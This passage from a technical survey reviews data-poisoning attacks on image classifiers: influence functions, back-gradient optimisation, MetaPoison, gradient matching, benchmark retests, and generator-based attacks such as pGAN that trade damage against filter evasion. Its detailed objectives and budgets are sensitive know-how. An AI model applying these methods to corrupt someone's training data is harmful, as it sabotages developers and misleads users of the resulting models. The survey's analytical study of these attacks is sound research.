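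Koh and Liang froze every layer of the victim network except the last, rather than training it from random parameters. They note that training the last layer alone is equivalent to logistic regression on the features the frozen layers produce. The inner problem was therefore convex. The deep network served only to convert pixels to features, which helped the attacker because a tiny change in the pixels made a large change in the features. The alterations were so small that rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file removes them, so an attacker would have to deliver the image in a more precise format.

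The estimates are less reliable for networks in which every layer is trained. Koh and Liang tested one such network, with 2,616 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss when they removed training examples and retrained. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports a wider set of tests, starting with networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also reduced it. Basu and colleagues retrained these networks from the parameters they already had, so a new random start cannot explain the errors. They found that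 the estimates were often wrong on larger image networks too.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reached a more favourable view. They divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts and found that three accounted for most of it: the difference between retraining from a random start and from the current parameters, the damping, and incomplete training. The estimates closely approximate a different quantity, the change in the network when one example is given less weight and changes to the network's other predictions and its parameters are penalised. Bae and colleagues suggest that this quantity is still useful for finding mislabelled examples and even for poisoning.

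That defence helps an attacker less than it helps a developer debugging a model. A victim who trains from scratch does not stay close to the attacker's parameters, so the attacker needs the answer to the original question. The problem also persists. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls the use of influence functions in deep networks an open challenge, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that their original form performs poorly in practice.

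### Back-gradient optimisation

Muñoz-González and colleagues gave up the assumption that training reaches a minimum. They replaced the inner problem with a fixed number $T$ of gradient-descent steps, each of the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{tr}}(\theta_t, x_c),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x_c$ the poisoned point. A step is an explicit formula, so the chain rule applies to it whether or not training has converged. Working backwards from the last step gives

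$$a_T = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T), \qquad a_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{dx_c} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^{\top} a_{t+1}.$$

$H_t$ and $M_t$ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at step $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $a_t$ measures how much a small change in the parameters at step $t$ would alter the final validation loss. Each term of the sum is the poisoned point's effect through one training step.

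In the line-fitting example from the convex case, the Hessian was 6, the mixed derivative 3, the slope of the validation loss −0.5, and the exact hypergradient 0.25. Unrolling from the fitted line with a step size of 0.1 approaches this value, giving 0.15 after one step, 0.21 after two and 0.247 after five. Each extra step adds another power of $(I - \eta H)$ to a sum that, multiplied by $\eta$, converges to the inverse Hessian. In this example, each step removes 60% of the remaining error. Where the loss curves less steeply, the error shrinks more slowly, so a short run misses more of the effect.

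The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues borrowed a solution from work on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They ran training in reverse, recovering the earlier parameters by adding back what each step had subtracted. With plain gradient descent the recovery is approximate, because the reversal uses the gradient at the later parameters, while the original step used the gradient at the earlier ones. Smaller steps make the recovery more accurate.

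The method includes a poisoned point's effect on every layer of the network, but it leaves out training beyond $T$ steps and does not account for other random initialisations. Muñoz-González and colleagues also optimised the points one at a time and gave each a fixed wrong label, so these attacks were not clean-label.

They first tested indiscriminate attacks on spam and ransomware detectors, which they trained from scratch on only 100 examples. On the spam data, poisoned points amounting to 15% of the total raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network with ten hidden units to 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. Points computed against one linear model did similar harm to the other and somewhat less to the network. Points computed against the network did much less harm to the linear models.

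On MNIST, the main target was a ten-class logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images. Sixty poisoned images, just under 6% of the total, almost doubled the error, a far larger increase than the same number of random label flips caused. In a second attack, designed to make the model classify 8s as 3s, 40 poisoned images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and left the error on other digits mostly unchanged.

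Muñoz-González and colleagues ran a much smaller attack on a deep network. They used a convolutional network, the standard design for images, which had more than 450,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images, about 1% of the total, raised its error slightly but not significantly. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoned images computed against logistic regression had no effect on the network.

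From this they concluded that deep networks seem more resilient to poisoning, "at least in this simple case", and they called the experiments preliminary. But a weak attack would produce the same result, and ten points optimised against one shortened training run may be poor choices for attacking a network with many minima. The experiment also measured only overall accuracy. Researchers who returned to the problem three years later used a different approximation and pursued a different goal.

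### MetaPoison

In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues argued that an attacker should seek poisoned images that work on average over many training runs, even if the gradient for each run is rough, rather than pursue accuracy on a single run. The attacker does not know the victim's random initialisation or the order in which training will use the data. When Huang and colleagues computed poisoned images against one surrogate network, the images overfitted to that network at that stage of training and failed on new ones.

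They therefore unrolled only two steps, where Muñoz-González and colleagues had used 60 to 200:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{tr}}(\theta_0, D_p), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{tr}}(\theta_1, D_p).$$

The training loss covers the clean and the poisoned images together. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images $D_p$ to lower

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_2^{(m)}\big),$$

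where the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target image with the label the attacker wants. The sum runs over 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training, from almost untrained to nearly finished. After each adjustment every network trains for one more epoch, a full pass through the data, and a network that reaches the end starts again from new random parameters. The poisoned images thus have to push the target towards the wrong label whenever they appear in training, whatever the starting point.

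To justify the short unrolling, Huang and colleagues cite other researchers' theorem that, under mild conditions, the error of such an approximation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Huang and colleagues also say that numerical errors accumulate in long unrollings, and that an exact gradient for one training run encourages overfitting to that run. MetaPoison omits the long-range effect of a poisoned image on training and instead uses many two-step unrollings at different stages of training.

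In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs (1%) in place and kept the correct labels. They limited the change to 8 of the 256 brightness levels per pixel, plus a slight shift in colour. For one pair of classes, they altered dog photographs to make the network classify a particular bird as a dog. Another pair was frogs and aeroplanes. They tested ten target images per pair and trained six victim networks from scratch for each target.

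At this budget, the target received the attacker's label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. For ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet-18, the success rate with dogs and birds was 72%. The rate fell steeply as the budget dropped from 1% to 0.1%, but some attacks worked with five altered images. Accuracy on other images hardly changed except at a budget of 10%.

The poisoned images also worked on networks other than the one they were computed on. Images computed on ResNet20 succeeded against 85% of victims using VGG13, an older and simpler design, but those computed on VGG13 succeeded against 26% of victims using ResNet20. Most victims in the study trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping images during training. With augmentation, the success rate on one network fell from 95% to 76%. Huang and colleagues also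 uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. The attack succeeded there just over 15% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

The attack required a lot of computation. Its authors reported that computing 500 poisoned images took about six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. Much of the work was passing the whole training set through all 24 networks.

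### Gradient matching

In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on MetaPoison, looked for a substitute that needed less computation. They started from the case of an attacker without constraints, who would insert the target image into the training set with the wrong label. Training would then follow the gradient of the adversarial loss along with the gradients from the other images. An attacker who cannot insert the target image can try to imitate its gradient with images that look normal and have correct labels.

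The method takes one network that has already been trained on clean data and keeps its parameters $\theta$ fixed. It then searches for small changes $\delta_i$ to $P$ training images that minimise

$$B(\delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta) \big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big\| \; \big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)\big\|}.$$

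The fraction is the cosine similarity between the gradient that would train the network to give the target the wrong label and the combined gradient of the poisoned images. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction because gradients vary greatly in size during training.

The reason this should work is visible in a single training step. If the victim moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the training gradient, then for small steps

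$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, g\rangle.$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the victim's normal training lowers the adversarial loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment lasts throughout training and the steps are small enough, training converges to a stationary point of the adversarial loss.

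The proof assumes that alignment lasts throughout the victim's training, which is the hardest part to achieve. The attacker creates alignment at one set of parameters, but the victim starts from a different set and passes through thousands of others. The objective also includes only the poisoned images, while the victim's gradient $g$ comes mostly from clean ones, whose gradients can point the other way. Geiping and colleagues call lasting alignment their strongest assumption, and their measurements on a ResNet-18 support it. The average alignment between the full training gradient and the adversarial gradient stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase on clean data.

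Gradient matching keeps the attacker's objective and the direction of a training step from the bilevel problem, but ignores every later consequence of that step. The attacker therefore needs only the images to be altered and one trained network, and can do without unrolling or the full training set.

Most of the CIFAR-10 tests again altered 1% of the training images in place and trained the victim models from scratch. When pixels could change by up to 16 brightness levels, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 90% of cases, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Data augmentation affected this attack more than it had MetaPoison. In one comparison, augmenting the victim's training data cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Applying random crops and flips while computing the poisoned images brought the rate back to 91%.

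The method needed little enough computation to attack models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues needed less than four GPU-hours, and they estimated that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 brightness levels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. The attack on Google's AutoML service altered 0.1% of the images, with more visible changes, and succeeded in one run out of five.

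These percentages make the attacker's task look easier than it is, because the method alters only images from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so a budget of 0.05% of the dataset is around half the images in a class such as Labradors. On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes has 5,000 training images, a budget of 1% is a tenth of one class.

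### One image or the whole test set

The success rates of MetaPoison and gradient matching do not overturn the 2017 finding, because they measure a different kind of attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to raise a deep network's error on test data in general, while the later attacks each targeted one chosen image. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so misclassifying one more of them lowers test accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Huang and colleagues present MetaPoison as overcoming the earlier failure, which it did for targeted attacks. They also report an indiscriminate version in an appendix, but the 40–90% success rate is for attacks on single images.

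Changing one prediction is probably easier than lowering accuracy broadly because it requires a smaller change to the decision boundary. A targeted attack has to bend the boundary around only one point, where the clean training data may do little to constrain it. An indiscriminate attack has to move the boundary where thousands of clean examples constrain it. A network with many parameters can often fit the poisoned and clean points at once, which helps a targeted attack but makes an indiscriminate one harder.

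### Retesting the attacks under common conditions

By 2020 published success rates for poisoning deep networks were high, but the experimental setups differed widely. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020; conference version 2021) retested several of the attacks. They first tested four that use heuristics instead of solving the bilevel problem. Feature collision alters an image until its internal representation in a network nearly matches the target's. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images. The hidden-trigger backdoor attack uses feature collision to match poisoned images to images that carry the trigger. The clean-label backdoor attack makes the original content of the poisoned images harder to recognise, so that the network relies on the trigger.

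Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack roughly as published, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials for each. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used data augmentation and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training image networks. The same change reduced the convex polytope attack's success rate from 88% to 19%. Replacing an older network with ResNet-18 cut the hidden-trigger attack's rate from 69% to as little as 18%. All four attacks became less effective when images could change by no more than 8 brightness levels. Some of the original "clean-label" images were so distorted that a person could not recognise them.

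They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning budget at 1% of the examples. Success rates changed without a consistent trend, and the ranking of two attacks reversed.

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark then tested every attack under the same conditions. In the transfer-learning test, a network trained on other images stays frozen and only a new last layer learns from 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker either knows the frozen network or has to use a surrogate. In the other test, victim networks train from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, and the score is the average over three network designs, one of which the attacker knows. Both tests poison 1% of the training images and limit changes to 8 brightness levels. The benchmark also added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope, which refines the convex polytope attack, and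 gradient matching.

| Attack | Success in original setting | Transfer learning, network known / unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% / 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% / 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% / 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% / 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% / 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% |

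The large fall from the first column to the last reflects both the switch to training from scratch and changes in other test conditions. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor began as attacks on pretrained networks, and they depend on internal representations that change little or not at all. Training from scratch removes that stability. The clean-label backdoor gives a fairer comparison, since both tests trained the victim networks from scratch and used 500 poisoned images. Its success rate still fell from 86% to 1% when the benchmark halved the permitted change to each pixel and used different networks and triggers.

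The benchmark included only one of this section's four methods, gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching was the only attack that worked more than occasionally against victims trained from scratch. The test was not entirely independent, because Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote the benchmark as well as the papers on MetaPoison and gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, gradient matching scored 32% and bullseye polytope scored 44%.

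In their own run of the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues reported an average success rate of 30% for gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The rate was 45% on ResNet-18, which the attacker knew, 36% on a similar modern design, and 8% on the older VGG11. The 45% was half the rate they had found on ResNet-18 with twice the permitted change per pixel. Computing the poisoned images on six networks, two of each design, raised the average to 41% and the rate on VGG11 to 35%, but this requires the attacker to guess which designs the victim might use.

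All these attacks also assume that the attacker has the exact image the model will see. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%. They did not repeat the test with gradient matching.

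## The first generator-based attacks and pGAN, 2017–2019

An attacker who wants to lower a network's overall accuracy needs many poisoned points, and in 2017 the bilevel methods computed them one at a time. Lu and colleagues later ran the back-gradient attack against a small convolutional network on MNIST. Generating 1,260 poisoned images (3% of the clean set) took 2,153 hours, or about 1.7 hours per image.

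The poisoning points were also often far from any genuine example, because an optimiser that only maximises damage moves a point wherever the loss rises. In 2018, Andrea Paudice and colleagues showed that a distance-based filter removes many such points. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues added constraints to the bilevel problem to help the points evade detection, but this made it even slower to solve.

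A generator could help with both problems. Once trained, it needs only a single pass through the network to produce each new poisoned point. If it has also learned what genuine data look like, its output should be harder to filter out. The first generator-based attack produced poisoned points faster but did not make them harder to filter out.

### An autoencoder for speed

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, studied models that keep retraining on the data they collect, such as speech recognisers on mobile devices. Their attacker knows the network's structure and exact weights, and submits one poisoned point $x_p$ with a label of the attacker's choice. In their equations, the model responds with one gradient step on that point:

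$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_p, \theta).$$

The attacker then measures the loss of the updated model $\theta'$ on a group of genuine examples. The derivative of that loss with respect to $x_p$ is a hypergradient unrolled over a single step, and it contains the mixed derivative $M$ from the convex case. Yang and colleagues thought $M$ was too difficult to calculate for a neural network, so their "direct gradient method" estimates the loss derivative by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring the loss again. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so every adjustment to $x_p$ takes hundreds or thousands of loss measurements.

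Their faster method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder turns a mislabelled starting image into a poisoned point, and the target model updates once. The attacker then computes the gradients of the genuine group's loss with respect to the genuine images, weights them by how much the loss has risen since the previous attempt, and uses them to adjust the autoencoder. Each round requires one update of the target model instead of one trial per pixel. However, the method is a heuristic and does not approximate the hypergradient, because these gradients measure how the loss responds to changes in the genuine images rather than the poisoned one.

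Yang and colleagues compared the two methods using groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 genuine examples. The table gives results for the smallest and largest groups. Before the attack, the models' accuracy was 96.82% on MNIST and 71.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and group size | Seconds per point, direct / autoencoder | Speed-up | Lowest accuracy, direct / autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 4.2 / 3.8 | 1.09× | 9.7% / 16.4% |
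| MNIST, 1,000 | 345.9 / 3.9 | 89× | 8.8% / 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 259.6 / 12.6 | 21× | 20.8% / 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 3,447.8 / 14.4 | 239× | 20.5% / 20.7% |

The 239-fold speed-up that Yang and colleagues quote in their abstract comes from the most favourable of these settings and is measured against a very slow baseline, which tests pixels one by one. Automatic differentiation, which the back-gradient attack used in the same year, gives the derivative for all pixels at once. Much of the gain probably came from dropping the pixel-by-pixel tests, which does not require a generator.

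The falls in accuracy are large for a single poisoned point, but the model's update uses only that point, with no clean examples to pull the parameters back. In one MNIST run, the mislabelled starting image alone lowered accuracy to about 70% before any optimisation. Yang and colleagues expected regular retraining on a larger scale to weaken the attack. Their figures involve no poisoning budget in the usual sense, so they cannot be compared with results for models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, overstates the falls by measuring them from 100% instead of from the clean model's accuracy. It gives the "accuracy degradation" as 91.1% for the direct method and 83.4% for the autoencoder, when the falls were 88 and 80 percentage points.

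Yang and colleagues called the target model the "discriminator", a term borrowed from GANs, but no part of their system compares poisoned points with genuine ones. The attacker therefore cannot accept less damage in return for making the points harder to detect. The countermeasure Yang and colleagues propose counts the incoming examples whose loss exceeds a threshold and checks the model's accuracy after too many warnings. Poisoned examples were easy to separate by loss on MNIST, where even their lowest loss was clearly above the highest loss from a normal example. Zhao and colleagues describe generative attacks in general as significantly harder to detect than earlier ones, but that is not true of this attack.

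### pGAN's two objectives

Luis Muñoz-González, who had also led the work on back-gradient optimisation, added a real discriminator with Pfitzner and colleagues in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019). Their attack, pGAN, trains three networks together: a generator $\mathcal G$, a discriminator $\mathcal D$ and a classifier $\mathcal C$ that represents the victim's model. The attacker chooses the label $Y_p$ of the poisoned points. In the main experiment, the classifier separates 3s from 5s, and every poisoned image has the label 5.

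The first objective is that of an ordinary GAN, restricted to the chosen class:

$$V(\mathcal D,\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_{z}\big[\log(1-\mathcal D(\mathcal G(z|Y_p)))\big]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_x(x|Y_p)}\big[\log \mathcal D(x|Y_p)\big]. \tag{1}$$

The second objective involves the classifier:

$$W(\mathcal C,\mathcal G)=-\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb E_{z}\big[L_{\mathcal C}(\mathcal G(z|Y_p))\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_x(x)}\big[L_{\mathcal C}(x)\big]\Big). \tag{2}$$

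$L_{\mathcal C}$ is the classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ is the share of poisoned points in the data on which it trains inside pGAN. The genuine points in this objective come from all the classes. Because of the minus sign, maximising $W$ is the same as training the classifier normally on the mixture. The full problem combines the two:

$$\min_{\mathcal G}\;\max_{\mathcal D,\,\mathcal C}\;\alpha\,V(\mathcal D,\mathcal G)+(1-\alpha)\,W(\mathcal C,\mathcal G). \tag{3}$$

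The stealth weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the classifier has no influence on the generator, and pGAN is an ordinary GAN that produces convincing 5s. At 0 the discriminator has no influence on the generator, and only the generator's output range limits what a poisoned point may look like. The stealth weight changes only the generator's objective, because the discriminator and the classifier each have their own.

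In each round of training, the discriminator takes a few steps on genuine and generated examples of the chosen class, the classifier takes a few on the mixture, and then the generator takes one against both. The discriminator's step in the paper's appendix has $\log \mathcal D(\mathcal G(z))$ where equation (1) has $\log(1-\mathcal D(\mathcal G(z)))$. This is presumably a misprint, since a discriminator trained that way would learn to score generated points as genuine. Muñoz-González and colleagues do report using the printed term in the generator's step, to avoid weak gradients early in training. The generator's step in the appendix also omits the factor $\lambda$ that equations (2) and (3) imply.

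### How the generator balances damage and concealment

The terms for genuine data do not depend on the generator. Without them, its problem is to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\big[\log(1-\mathcal D(\mathcal G(z)))\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\lambda\,\mathbb E_z\big[L_{\mathcal C}(\mathcal G(z))\big].$$

A small example shows where the balance falls. Suppose that 90% of genuine 5s are ordinary, with a classifier loss of 0.1, and that 10% are borderline, a little like 3s, with a loss of 1. The generator can change only $q$, the share of its images that are borderline. Hold the classifier fixed and let the discriminator be the best possible one, which gives each kind of image the score $p_x/(p_x+p_p)$, where $p_x$ is how common that kind is among genuine images and $p_p$ how common it is among generated ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

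$$\log\frac{q/(q+0.1)}{(1-q)/(1.9-q)}=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\lambda\,(1-0.1).$$

The left-hand side is the reduction in concealment from making a few more borderline images, and the right-hand side is the increase in loss. Solving for $q$ at several settings gives the following results, where the last column assumes that the discriminator sees equal numbers of genuine and generated images.

| Stealth weight $\alpha$ | Share $\lambda$ in pGAN's training | Borderline share of generated images | Discriminator accuracy |
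|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 11% | 50.4% |

When the generated images match the genuine ones exactly ($q$ = 0.1), the left-hand side is zero. The right-hand side is positive for any stealth weight below 1, so the generator always gains by moving at least slightly away from the genuine distribution. This is why the accuracy of pGAN's discriminator never falls to chance. In an ordinary GAN, 50% accuracy can be a sign that training has succeeded, but Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that pGAN needs a different stopping rule.

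The last row of the table shows why a small share of poison during training makes the attack weak. The factor $\lambda$ multiplies the reward for damage but not the reward for concealment, so cutting it to a tenth has almost the same effect as raising the stealth weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Muñoz-González and colleagues likewise explain that the gradients from the classifier become tiny compared with those from the discriminator. They trained generators at a stealth weight of 0.2 with different values of $\lambda$, then used each to supply 20% of a new classifier's training data. The generators trained with a small $\lambda$ did less harm, even though they supplied the same share of the data as the others.

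In the real system, the classifier also trains on the poisoned points, which lowers its loss on them, so the generator has to keep adjusting. GANs are already unstable to train, and a generator may produce only a few kinds of output (mode collapse). Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that pGAN is prone to both problems.

### What pGAN leaves out of the bilevel problem

In the bilevel problem, the attacker maximises the trained model's loss on clean validation data. pGAN's generator instead raises the classifier's loss on the poisoned points. Its gradient passes through the classifier's current output with the parameters held fixed, not through the training that produced them, so it needs neither the Hessian nor the mixed derivative. The generator's objective also lacks any direct measure of harm to performance on clean data, which even Yang and colleagues had kept as their reward.

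In the line-fitting example from the convex case, an attacker who slid a poisoned point sideways from $x=1$ along the hypergradient reached $x=5.85$, where the validation loss is 0.685. Suppose the attacker instead follows pGAN's rule without a discriminator, moving the point to increase its own squared error under the current line and then refitting the line. The point stops at $x=2.5$, where the validation loss is 0.5, because the fitted line is flat there and a sideways move no longer changes the point's error. The hypergradient at that position is still positive, about 0.18, but pGAN's rule does not use it.

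pGAN's rule did considerable damage in this example, just not the most possible. With the stealth weight at 0, attacker and model share one loss, the simplification to which Lu and colleagues object. Muñoz-González and colleagues themselves call that version a suboptimal approximation of the bilevel attacks. A plausible reason for it to work on digits is that a 3-like image labelled 5 has a high loss, and fitting it means moving the boundary into territory where genuine 3s lie. Nothing in the equations guarantees this, so the case for pGAN depends on its experiments.

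An attacker can use a generator and still keep the bilevel objective. Lu and colleagues trained a generator with hypergradients in 2022, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) follows their formulation with generators that start from random noise. Three of pGAN's authors have since built the trade-off between damage and concealment into a bilevel problem for regression. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues mention GANs only as one earlier way to account for detection.

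### From two Gaussians to handwritten digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first illustrated the attack on two slightly overlapping clouds of artificial points, drawn from Gaussian distributions and separated by logistic regression. At a stealth weight of 1, the poisoned points covered the cloud whose label they carried. As the weight fell, they shifted towards the overlap, and at 0.2 most would still have passed for genuine. At 0, they lay outside the overlap, far from the genuine points with the same label.

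The same example also showed that concealment weakened the attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues added eight poisoned points to 40 genuine ones (20% of the clean set) and trained a new classifier. Points generated with no concealment moved its decision boundary a long way, but those generated with any concealment had very little effect. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the problem, which has two features, nearly separable classes and a linear classifier.

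The main tests used deep networks with about 1.3 million parameters on two pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. The poisoned images carried the label 5 or ankle boot. For each stealth weight, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained five generators and tested each in ten runs. Every run began with 1,000 genuine training images, 500 per class, and poisoned images replaced genuine ones from the chosen class. An outlier filter then screened the data, and the classifier trained on what was left.

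On MNIST, the most damaging stealth weight tested was 0.1, and higher weights did less damage. At 0.1, test error rose from 2.5% with no poison to more than 12% when poisoned images made up 40% of the training set. All the poisoned images went into one class, where they replaced 400 of the 500 images labelled 5, or 80% of the class.

Fashion-MNIST was harder to poison even though its clean error was higher, at 4.75%. Muñoz-González and colleagues infer that vulnerability depends on the shape of the problem as well as on how well the classes separate. They do not test this explanation, and two pairs of classes are too few to settle it.

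At a stealth weight of 0.3, many of the generated digits mixed features of a 3 and a 5, often differing from a genuine 5 only in the top stroke. The generated footwear looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots. Some of the digits were closer to a 3, however, so a person checking the labels might have objected to them. pGAN assumes that the attacker controls the labels, and the stealth weight limits how strongly its discriminator enforces resemblance to genuine data.

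### The filter test

The filter was a distance-based one that Paudice and colleagues had found effective against earlier optimised attacks. It measures how far each training image lies from its nearest neighbours in a small random sample of trusted images with the same label, and discards the most distant. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the defender 500 trusted images per class, which is more trusted data than many developers have. They set the threshold to discard either 5% or 10% of genuine data.

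At stealth weights of 0.1 and above, the filter rejected a smaller fraction of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones. A filter that does this slightly increases the share of poison in the data it passes. Genuine data include unusual examples, such as badly written digits. The discriminator keeps the generator from producing such examples, so the poisoned images are more typical of the class than the average genuine image is.

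At a stealth weight of 0, with no discriminator involved, the filter still caught only a modest share of the poisoned images. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that 3s and 5s are so similar that even an undisguised 3 labelled 5 lies close to the genuine 5s. If so, part of pGAN's success against the filter comes from the choice of digits, and that part might not carry over to classes that look less alike. The test also covered only one type of filter, and distance between pixels is a crude measure of whether a label fits an image.

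### The only rival

Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare pGAN with a bilevel attack. They thought existing bilevel attacks required too much computation for networks and datasets of this size, especially when the attack was also constrained to avoid detection. Researchers did not compare the two approaches directly until later.

They also thought it unfair to compare pGAN with ordinary label flipping, which makes no attempt to avoid detection, so they built a stealthier version that flips labels only on the images closest to the average of the other class. On MNIST, pGAN at a stealth weight of 0.1 raised the error more than this stealthier version did. The label-flipping attack made the classifier confuse 3s and 5s in both directions, while pGAN mainly made it label 3s as 5s.

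This comparison shows that a trained generator can beat a simple heuristic, but it does not measure how much damage an attacker gives up by abandoning the hypergradient. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain label flipping does more harm than pGAN when there is no defence, but the pGAN paper states this only as an expectation and tests just a less detectable version of label flipping.

### Larger training sets and narrower goals

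In another test, Muñoz-González and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 20% and increased the training set from 1,000 images to 10,000. The gap in error between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank, even though there were ten times as many poisoned images. They attribute this to the greater stability of a model trained on more data. The result weakens one of the main arguments for generators, because producing poisoned points with little compute is most useful against large training sets, where the points had the least effect.

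Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that large datasets remain vulnerable to attacks with a narrower goal. To test this, they tried to make a ten-digit classifier label 3s as 5s. They trained pGAN with a surrogate trained only on those two digits, then poisoned the ten-digit classifier's training set of 10,000 images. With 4% of the data poisoned, the proportion of 3s labelled as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. Because 3s are about a tenth of the test images, overall error rose only slightly, and an owner monitoring total accuracy could easily miss the change.

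The 4% poisoning budget again looks smaller than it was. Four per cent of 10,000 images is 400, all labelled 5, while a random sample of 10,000 MNIST images contains only about 900 genuine 5s. The attack also targeted a whole class rather than one chosen image, so its success rate is not comparable with those of MetaPoison or gradient matching.

The ten-digit experiment is also the closest the study comes to testing transfer. In the two-class experiments, the victim's network had the same design as the classifier inside pGAN. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that an attacker with less knowledge could use a surrogate, and the two-digit surrogate did work against the ten-digit model. But the two networks had the same hidden layers and differed mainly in their output, a much smaller difference than an attacker would face with a victim of unknown design.

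## Generators used for backdoors, shared training and whole datasets, 2019–2026

Muñoz-González and colleagues designed pGAN mainly to lower a classifier's accuracy. From 2019, other researchers used generators to plant backdoors, alter every image in a dataset and attack models that many parties train together. Some of these generators output whole images, while others output only the noise that the attacker adds to an existing image.

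### Clean-label backdoors

In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to images from various classes and labels them all as the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a developer can easily find such images. They poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ranked the whole set by loss under a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. A person who checked the 300 images with the highest loss would find about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels are plainly wrong.

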